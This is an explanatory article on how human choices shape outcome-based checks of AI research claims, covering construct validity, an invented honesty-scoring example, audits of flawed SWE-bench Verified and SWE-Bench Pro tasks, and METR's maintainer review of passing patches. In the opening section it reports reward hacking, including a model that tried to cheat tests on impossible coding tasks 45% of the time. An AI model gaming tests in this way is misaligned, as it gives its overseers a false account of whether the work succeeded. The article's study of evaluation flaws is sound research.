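# Human judgment inside outcome-based checks of AI research claims

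## What an outcome check is and where human choices enter it

AI research produces many claims that one thing works better than another: a new training method improves coding, a new model beats last year's, a technique makes models lie less. Researchers settle such claims in two broad ways. An *outcome check* settles a claim by a recorded result, such as passed tests, a score or a win. Counting how many of 100 games one chess program wins against another is an outcome check, because nobody has to assess the program's style of play. A *judgment check* settles a claim by a person's or a model's assessment of the work, as when a referee reads a paper and recommends that a journal accept it.

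Both outcome checks and judgment checks can be automated. A language model that grades an essay performs a judgment check, even though no person takes part. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a census of nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring procedure). An outcome scorer compares an answer, or the state in which an AI agent left a database, with a known truth. A model acting as judge grades plausibility, so a confident and well-formed fabrication can pass.

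Either kind of check can fail good work, which is a *false rejection*, or pass bad work, which is a *false acceptance*.

The difference between the two kinds matters more as AI systems produce research faster than people can read it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that reviewers who must get through large volumes of AI-generated work quickly will miss more mistakes, and that training on human approval tends to leave behind the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. A computer can run ten thousand tests overnight, and persuasive prose does not affect the results. But outcome checks are vulnerable to *reward hacking*, which means raising the score in a way the check's designers did not intend. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests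 45% of the time by default.

Another, less obvious difficulty is that someone has to decide what to test, how to score it and what to compare it with before a computer can run the test.

### From a claim to a verdict

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) borrows a vocabulary for these decisions from psychological testing. A *measurement* assigns a value to a property of a system, such as a score of 15 out of 20 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. An *evaluation* interprets that value in context, and a *claim* is what someone then asserts or decides about the system. A claim may be about a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. It may also be about a *construct*, which people cannot measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning, coding ability or honesty. For a construct,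 researchers have to measure something else in its place, called a *proxy*.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. It is stricter than reliability, which requires only that a measure give consistent results under the same conditions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

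Validity in this sense belongs to the inference someone draws from a score. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, in a passage that Salaudeen and colleagues quote: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the more evidence the claim needs. In a policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), the same team uses the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The same score gives weaker support to a claim about specialized science in general, since GPQA covers three sciences and one question format, and little support to the claim that the model has general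 graduate-level reasoning.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) describes a chain of decisions that runs from defining a phenomenon, through the task, its items and the code, to the final statement about validity. For the claim that a new method or model beats an old one, the chain from claim to verdict has seven steps.

1. Name the construct. People do this, and one word can cover several choices. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of mathematical ability: a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human cognition.

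2. Choose a proxy. Here people decide which measurable quantity will stand in for the construct. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three things that pass under the name of "success" for an AI agent: whether it handled the task, whether it respected the policy it worked under, and whether its decision to commit was right. Earlier work, the paper argues, treated benchmark scores, the verdicts of model judges and checks of an agent's recorded steps as interchangeable proxies for all of this.

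3. Choose the items or tests. A program may draw a random sample, but a person has defined the pool. Ease of scoring influences the choice. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks whether a benchmark of tool use samples the full range of that behavior or only the part that suits automated scoring, such as the rate at which calls to outside software succeed. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks such as HCAST, a set of software tasks, include too few tasks that are hard to grade, and may therefore overestimate what models can do on long projects.

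4. Fix the reference answers. A *reference answer* is the label, solution or decision against which the check scores an output; researchers often call it ground truth. For arithmetic a computer can generate the answers. For most other subjects people write them, and an error in the key turns into a false rejection of every correct reply to that question.

5. Fix the scoring rule. This is the procedure that turns raw outputs into a pass, a fail or a number. People decide what earns partial credit, which formats count and where the pass mark lies, and a computer then applies the rule. One of the nine benchmarks in the census mentioned above shipped with a scorer that graded only the form of a submission or the agent's own report about it, so invented values could score as high as true ones. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a badly placed threshold can spoil a claim even when the underlying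 measurement is perfect.

6. Choose the baseline, meaning the existing method or model with which to compare the new one. People also decide how much effort to spend on making the baseline perform well. The computer runs both.

7. Infer from the score to the claim. A person, or increasingly a model, reads the numbers and writes the sentence that goes into the abstract.

The computer's share of this fits on one line. Let x₁ to xₙ be the items, y₁ to yₙ the reference answers, ℓ the scoring rule and f the model under test. The score is then the average

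s(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the new method wins if s(new) − s(baseline) exceeds some margin t. People supplied the items, the answers, the rule, the baseline and the margin before the computer started, and the construct appears nowhere in the formula. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides the matter in a similar way, into a model, evaluation data, a metric and a decision rule. It asks anyone who relies on a score to specify the intended inference and the conditions under which that inference holds.

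### One claim, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much can depend on these steps. Suppose a laboratory claims that its training method, X, makes models more honest. Two teams test the claim by asking the same model the same 1,000 factual questions before and after training. Before training, the model gives 700 right answers and 250 wrong ones, and says "I don't know" 50 times. Afterwards, it gives 550 right answers and 120 wrong ones, and says "I don't know" 330 times.

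Team A defines honesty as not stating falsehoods, while Team B defines it as saying what one believes. To find out what the model believes, Team B asks the model each question ten more times in multiple-choice form, with no option to abstain, and counts an answer as the model's belief if it comes up at least nine times. The model has such a stable answer to 800 of the questions, both before and after training.

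| Step | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Not stating falsehoods | Saying what one believes |
| Proxy | Share of replies without a false statement | Share of replies in line with the model's stable answers |
| Items | 1,000 factual questions | The same questions |
| Reference answers | A key based on an encyclopedia | The model's own stable answer, or "none" |
| Scoring rule | "I don't know" always passes | "I don't know" passes only where the model has no stable answer |
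| Baseline | The model before training | The same model |
| Score before X | 75% | 85% |
| Score after X | 88% | 77% |
| Inference | X makes models more honest | X makes models less honest |

Team B counts 850 passes before training and 770 after. Before training, the model gave its stable answer to all 800 questions where it had one. On the other 200, it admitted ignorance 50 times, which also passes, and guessed 150 times. After training, it gave its stable answer to only 620 of the 800 questions and said "I don't know" to the remaining 180, which Team B counts as concealment. On the other 200, it admitted ignorance 150 times. Method X made the model say "I don't know" more often, both when it had no stable answer and when it had one.

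Both sets of choices are defensible, but each has a weakness. Team A would give a perfect score to a model that answered every question with "I don't know". Team B has to assume that a repeated answer reveals a belief, which is a substantial assumption about a language model. Neither team made an arithmetical mistake, and if either repeated its test with the same result, the disagreement would remain. Someone has to decide what honesty means before anyone can tell whether Team A's verdict is a false acceptance, as Team B's definition implies, or Team B's is a false rejection, as Team A's definition implies.

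A smaller change can have a similar effect. Suppose the untrained model scores 90% on Team A's measure when its instructions include one added sentence asking it to admit uncertainty. Method X then scores two points below that baseline, even though Team A has kept the same construct, questions, answer key and scoring rule. Both teams also make a large inference at the last step, from one model's answers to factual questions to the honesty of models in general, which presumably includes what they say about their own actions.

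Real benchmarks can disagree for the same sort of reason. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a method for auditing benchmarks, traces conflicting rankings to differences in rubrics, framing and the scope of what is measured. It recommends against treating such disagreement as noise.

### Two ways of sorting research tasks

Counting the replies in the example needed no expertise, but choosing between the two meanings of honesty did. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, calls these two kinds of task *crisp* and *fuzzy*. As Bowkis and colleagues describe his distinction, crisp tasks have clear evaluation criteria, verifiable success, and a correct answer on which experts reliably agree. Examples include proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts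 may disagree about whether an output is good. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described a setting in which the truth exists but researchers usually cannot access it and have to build proxies for it.

Crisp and fuzzy are the ends of a spectrum, and fuzzy tasks are not always difficult. People can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they would struggle to write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues use "hard-to-supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They also observe that tasks that look crisp involve many judgment calls. For example, an agent that automatically searches for bad behavior in another model must decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results.

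In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts areas of research into three kinds by the questions evaluators ask about them. In *number-go-up* research, they mainly ask whether a clear, quantitative metric improved. His main example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In *normal science*, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. He includes physics and biology here, and also mathematics, because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. *Conceptual research*, such as philosophy or futurism, is work that people cannot evaluate mainly by experiment or formal proof, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing about it.

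These kinds of research cut across the division between capabilities and alignment. Capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems able to do more, contains a good deal of number-go-up work and some normal science. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, can have numbers too, and Carlsmith lists honesty metrics among them. People dispute whether alignment research is harder to verify overall than capabilities research. Work on Method X becomes number-go-up research once a team adopts a proxy for honesty. Adopting the proxy is a fuzzy task, and a conceptual one to the extent that no experiment can settle what honesty is.

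For any outcome check, it helps to know which choices the computation leaves open, who made them, and how much they affect the result. A claim about a criterion may leave little to decide, while a claim about a construct always requires choosing at least the proxy. These choices may come from the method's developers, who gain from a good score, from benchmark builders who had never heard of the method, or from a model. Replacing one defensible choice with another and rerunning the check shows how much the result depends on that choice. For method X, a different baseline turned a gain of 13 points into a loss of two, and a different construct, with the proxy and scoring that followed from it, turned the same gain into a loss of eight.

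## Coding benchmarks whose tests rejected correct solutions: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Tests can reject correct solutions even in coding, where outcome checks seem to need little human judgment because anyone can check a program by running it. From 2024, AI companies reported their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks graded automatically by running tests. OpenAI had selected the tasks from an older benchmark. In February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting the scores, and five months later it withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended. In both cases, one of its main reasons was that the tests often rejected correct solutions.

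### How SWE-bench scores a code change

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from the public history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files. Further filtering left 2,294 tasks. In each one, a model receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix. It must produce a *patch*, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests.

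Two groups of tests then decide the result. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the original human fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch scores 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise, so a single unfair test is enough to fail a correct patch. The benchmark score is the share of tasks with a 1.

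The fail-to-pass tests act as the reference answer, but developers wrote them to confirm that one particular fix worked, and they often settled its details in a discussion that the model cannot read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. In the issue, a user reports that the library ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test requires the code to warn that the setting is out of date, using exact wording that the developers agreed on while reviewing the fix and that nobody could work out from the issue.

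OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks for two problems: descriptions that were too vague and tests that might reject valid solutions. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on both problems. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped every task with a 2 or a 3 on either problem, so one developer could remove a task that the other two considered fair. This rule and a screen for other major problems removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

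Removing tasks that reviewers judged unfair roughly doubled the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, with no change to the model. The new set contained more easy tasks, which explains part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

### Narrow and wide tests

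By early 2026 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It covers the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every flaw they reported.

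They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be materially flawed. In 49 tasks (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow because they enforced implementation details that the description left open. In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that the description never asked for. The remaining seven flawed tasks (5.1%) had other problems.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 can reject a correct solution because of a function's name. The task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program so that the diagrams show the types programmers have declared for variables, for example as "a : String". The developer who wrote the original fix put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, and the test file starts by importing that function, but the name does not appear in the issue. If a model writes a fix that draws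 every diagram correctly but calls its own function `read_type_hint`, the test file fails to load, and the model fails the task before any test in the file has checked a diagram.

In sympy-18199 the test is too wide. The function `nthroot_mod`, from a library for symbolic mathematics, looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is always a solution, and the issue reports that the function misses it. With n = 5, a = 17 × 17 and p = 17, for example, it should return 0 and does not. A model can fix this by adding the missing case. But the original pull request resolved three separate issues at once, and it also extended the function to moduli p that are not prime. The benchmark's description covers one of the three issues and its tests cover all of them. OpenAI found that models often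 implemented the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Both examples are clear, but reviewers also have to decide how much a competent developer should infer from a short bug report. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) describe an issue reporting that negative hours cause an error, where the tests also check negative minutes. They counted the task as flawed because they had chosen to be very strict. Someone else could reasonably say that a good engineer fixing the hours would check the minutes too.

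### From 138 tasks to all 500

If OpenAI's engineers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 82 / 500 = 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is flawed. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Its model usually solved those, so their tests accept at least one solution, but they might still reject other correct ones. If all 82 tasks were impossible, a model could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best result in early 2026.

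Brand and Denain, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, had estimated a much lower error rate in June 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. Also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gave 10%. They concluded that between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, and called this relatively low.

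The choice of tasks to inspect could explain part of the gap between 10% and 16.4%, but probably not most of it. Applying Brand and Denain's rate of 35% to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives 48 flawed tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is still within their range. The main difference is that Brand and Denain called 35% of the hard tasks they reviewed flawed, while OpenAI's reviewers called 59.4% flawed. Six or more engineers per task will notice more problems than two authors. The engineers may also have applied a different standard, although Brand and Denain had tried to be strict enough to produce an upper bound. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now carries the label "Flawed" and still gives the estimate of 5–10%.

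A third estimate covers all 500 tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The answer from both models was no for 117 tasks, or 23%. The estimate does not cover tests that are too lenient.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its many audits

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it advised other developers to report results on SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had designed with false rejections in mind. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe how people added a list of requirements to each task and, where the tests depended on particular names, a list of the functions and classes to create. Such a list would have included `get_annotation`. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute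 the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, but some of it may have occurred because the tasks are harder with less information.

The additions did not solve the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents examined each task, ran its tests and studied the surrounding code, and then a researcher made the final decision. This review labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%.

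OpenAI renamed its earlier categories of narrow tests and wide tests to "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", respectively, and added two more. A *misleading prompt* points the model toward the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an example in which the instructions call for one space and the hidden test requires two. *Low-coverage tests* check too little of what the task asks for, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. The two groups disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

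OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. Other teams have reviewed the same 731 tasks and reached quite different totals. *One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes a training method for coding agents, excluded only tasks for which someone had published specific evidence of a defect. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of test writing, used a language model to rate each task's tests from 0 to 100 and set the pass mark at 80. Scale AI and Reflection AI carried out the most extensive revision, reported by Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

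| Source of the count | What counted against a task | Tasks, out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | Published evidence of a defect in that task | 113 (15%) |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken, among tasks that a filter had flagged | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken, among the same flagged tasks | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two models agree that the tests reject a reasonable fix | 258 (35%) |
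| *SWEPatchTest* | A model's quality rating misses the pass mark of 80 | 270 (37%) |
| Dan and colleagues | The team repaired or removed the task | 480 (66%) |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. About half of the 480 tasks in the last row had defects in the grading software or computing environment, which someone reading only the description and tests would not see. But the two OpenAI rows refer to the same flagged tasks and categories, and their counts still differ by 49.

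Dan and colleagues also had to decide how to repair a task whose tests require something the description omits. They chose to add the missing requirement to the description rather than loosen the test, because they held that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. In one task, a model had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but a natural reading of the instructions led to "Sample.app". After the engineers added an instruction to remove the extension, all five systems shown in their comparison solved the task, which no earlier system had solved.

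To validate an edited task description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new description alone. The team kept the edit only if that fix passed the hidden tests. But adding to the description also changes what the benchmark measures, because the model has less to work out for itself. The best system now scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks.

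### How a model can pass a broken task

At the time of OpenAI's July audit, the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. Combined with the estimate that 30% of the tasks are broken, this has an odd consequence. A rate of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed and 144 failed. About 219 tasks are broken. Even if every one of the 144 failures fell on a broken task, the model would still have passed the other 75. In general,

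share broken and passed ≥ share passed + share broken − 1,

which here gives 0.803 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.103. At least a tenth of all tasks were therefore both broken and passed. With the agents' count of 200 broken tasks the minimum is 7.7%, and with the engineers' count of 249 it is 14.4%.

The same numbers are consistent with a pass rate on sound tasks anywhere from 72% to 100%. The model may have passed all 512 sound tasks, or as few as 368 if it passed every broken one.

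A model can pass a broken task if its tests cover too little. In an example from Dan and colleagues, the task asks for a new cache, a store that keeps recent results for reuse. The tests only check what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes. But low-coverage tests are too rare to explain all the passes. By the agents' count, about 30 tasks had such tests, while the model passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, the figures were about 69 and at least 105. So the model must also have passed tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. It could do so if it happened to choose the same name or wording as the original developer.

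A model may also pass a narrow test because it remembers the original fix. *Contamination* means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data, and it is a risk for both benchmarks because they use public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A narrow test gives a model that has seen the original fix an advantage over an equally skilled model that has to guess.

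Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect by rewriting the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and renaming and rearranging the code without changing what it does. The scores of the models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, which suggests that the models did worse because the material was no longer familiar, not simply because the problems were harder. OpenAI found that contamination was rarer and milder on SWE-Bench Pro. Some developers now screen for contamination. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic excluded tasks that showed signs of memorization from its headline results for Claude Opus 4.7.

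The tests in SWE-bench Verified also accept some incorrect patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write additional tests, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones and lowered the leading system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers would also decline to merge many passing patches. Aggarwal and Hu instead had a model loosen the tests that seemed too strict. This would add 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks to each of the top 30 systems' scores and change the rank of 28 of those systems.

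Both corrections can introduce new errors. One of the new tests in *SWE-ABS* supplies a password that is not text, and it fails 25 patches that do not convert it. Yu and colleagues consider this a real bug that the old test missed. But the issue, as they summarize it, asks for a change in how Django passes the password to another program and does not mention such passwords, so a strict reviewer might call the new test too broad. The loosened tests, in turn, may accept wrong patches. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that both judges had considered fair, 29% of the previously failed patches passed, compared with 61% for the tests that had seemed too strict. They therefore treat the gains in score as upper bounds.

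### Finding the flaws

A test can fail because either the patch or the test is wrong, and rerunning it does not show which. Calling the failure a false rejection requires reading the issue and deciding whether the patch meets its requirements. In all of these audits, people or models made that decision.

The auditors used outcomes to choose which tasks to review. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and Brand and Denain selected tasks that no leading system had solved. This saves a lot of work, but it tends to find tests that are too strict. A task whose tests are too weak usually looks solved, so a review of failures is likely to miss it.

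The strongest reason for optimism is that this kind of judgment has become much cheaper. OpenAI says flaws are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago, because models can now inspect descriptions, tests and failed attempts in depth. Aggarwal and Hu paid $94 for two models to judge 1,343 tasks, or about seven cents per task. For comparison, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing flags and correcting tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Aggarwal and Hu also tested their models on tasks that earlier evidence had clearly marked as fair or unfair, leaving out any they had used to develop the models' instructions. Together, the two models flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones.

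Cheap audits also make it practical to check a benchmark before anyone relies on it. OpenAI now recommends that developers not take tests from old pull requests, but even new benchmarks that follow this advice may need checking. DeepSWE's developers wrote the descriptions of its 113 coding tasks from scratch and reviewed them. *TestJack* (2026), which presents a method for auditing such benchmarks, nevertheless reports that 29 of the descriptions leave out a requirement that most otherwise successful models then miss.

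However, Aggarwal and Hu could measure the model judges' accuracy only because OpenAI's reviewers and another team had already labelled or repaired many tasks by hand. They also tested the judges on clear cases, where the two models agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Across all of SWE-bench Verified, which includes the borderline tasks, kappa was 0.61.

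The judges' instructions also affected how many unfair tasks they caught. Aggarwal and Hu explained what counts as a reasonable fix and told the judges that tests may try the same function on related inputs. By that standard, the test with negative minutes would probably be fair. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced these instructions with one paragraph that named the four possible scores without defining them, the judges caught 72% of the known unfair tasks in the development set, down from 81%.

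## Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would not merge

Tests can make a model look better than it is, because code can pass them and still be unfit to use. It may be hard to read, violate a project's conventions or break something that no test covers. Open-source maintainers consider all of this when they decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main code.

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which maintainers decided whether they would merge patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

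### The review and its control

METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, released between mid-2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

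The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would real contributions, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close the patch was to one they would merge. The review was more lenient than a real one because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had instructed the models to include proper ones.

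Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also had its maintainers review a random half of the original human patches for the 95 issues, 47 in total. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 32 (68%).

This makes it harder to use a maintainer's decision as a reference answer. If a model reproduced the merged human code exactly, it would score 100% on the tests, but these maintainers would accept its code only about 68% of the time.

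### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of their patches that maintainers accepted. METR's headline figure is smaller, at 24.2 points, because it adjusts for the 68%.

The adjustment works as follows. Suppose that a share T of a model's patches deserves merging, and that maintainers accept 68% of the deserving patches and none of the others. The share they accept is then M = 0.68 × T, so

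T = M / 0.68.

METR's two gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68, the share of human patches that maintainers accepted, gives 34%. The test scores need no adjustment, since all the human patches pass the tests. The choice to adjust therefore reduces the gap from 35 points to 24.

There is a good case for adjusting the raw figure, because it counts the maintainers' inconsistency against the models. But dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers wrongly refuse AI patches and human patches equally often. METR notes that they may have recognized some of the human patches, which are already part of their projects. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjustment too small. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16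 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

Much of the inconsistency seems to concern finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR repeated its analysis with 80% progress as the pass mark, and also for subsets of the models and projects.

| Analysis | Test score minus maintainers' score, in points | Growth of that gap per year, in points (standard error) |
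|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the 68% | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Unadjusted, with 80% progress as the pass mark | 23.8 | 12.3 (4.0) |
| Adjusted, only models that led the field at their release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| Adjusted, pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every version of the analysis shows a substantial gap, but its size varies a lot between projects. The models may be worse at meeting pytest's standards, or the one maintainer who reviewed the pytest patches may be strict. These data can't separate the two explanations, because METR assigned each patch to a single maintainer. Averaging over many patches reduces the effect of a reviewer's random inconsistency, but not the effect of consistent differences in strictness between reviewers.

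The evidence on the trend is weak, as METR acknowledges. In the main analysis, the gap grows by 9.6 points a year, which is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Without the adjustment, the growth would be clearly significant. Among models that led the field when they were released, the growth is small relative to its error, and for scikit-learn the gap shrinks.

### What the maintainers objected to

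The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Patches with either of the first two problems are false acceptances by the benchmark's own standard, since the tests should catch both. The tests do not measure code quality, so a badly written patch that works is a false acceptance only if someone reads the score as a measure of mergeable code.

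The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among those that passed. Claude Opus 4 raised the share of accepted patches very little. Its main improvement was that many patches failed only on quality, where earlier models' patches had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

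Judging code by maintainers' decisions instead of tests can change which model looks better. METR also reported its results as *time horizons*, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4 when judged by the tests (39 minutes to 35), but a shorter one when judged by the maintainers (two minutes to four). Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from 50 minutes to eight. METR considers the large overall drop its most reliable finding about time horizons, but warns that the individual estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length.

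A newer benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, shows a larger reversal. It reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also reflects design preferences and a taste judge's score. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a basic rate of 56.8% for GPT-5.5 and 46.5% for Claude Fable 5. On the tasteful rate, Claude Fable 5 led with 29.1%, while GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9%, behind three Anthropic models.

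METR had noticed the problem in a pilot in August 2025. Its *Research Update* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a project could merge as it stood, though 11 of these had already failed the tests. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault that METR later told its maintainers to overlook. Three of the four also had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not correctly implement the core of the task.

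A patch that isn't ready to merge may still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers spent on a task. METR's staff made these estimates, which they call very rough, by comparing the patches with the human versions.

### Good patches that fail the tests

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. When METR's maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This supports the assumption, which had seemed hard to reconcile with the audit in which OpenAI judged most of the benchmark's hard tasks to be flawed.

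OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could fail some correct solution, whereas METR counted issues where a model had submitted a patch that failed the tests but that a maintainer would merge. A test that requires the function name `get_annotation` is flawed whatever a model submits, but it produces a false rejection in METR's sense only if the model's patch draws the diagrams correctly and is clean enough to merge.

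The samples differ too. OpenAI reviewed tasks that its model often failed, where unfair tests are most common. METR did not choose its 27 issues at random; they came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample that small, finding one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

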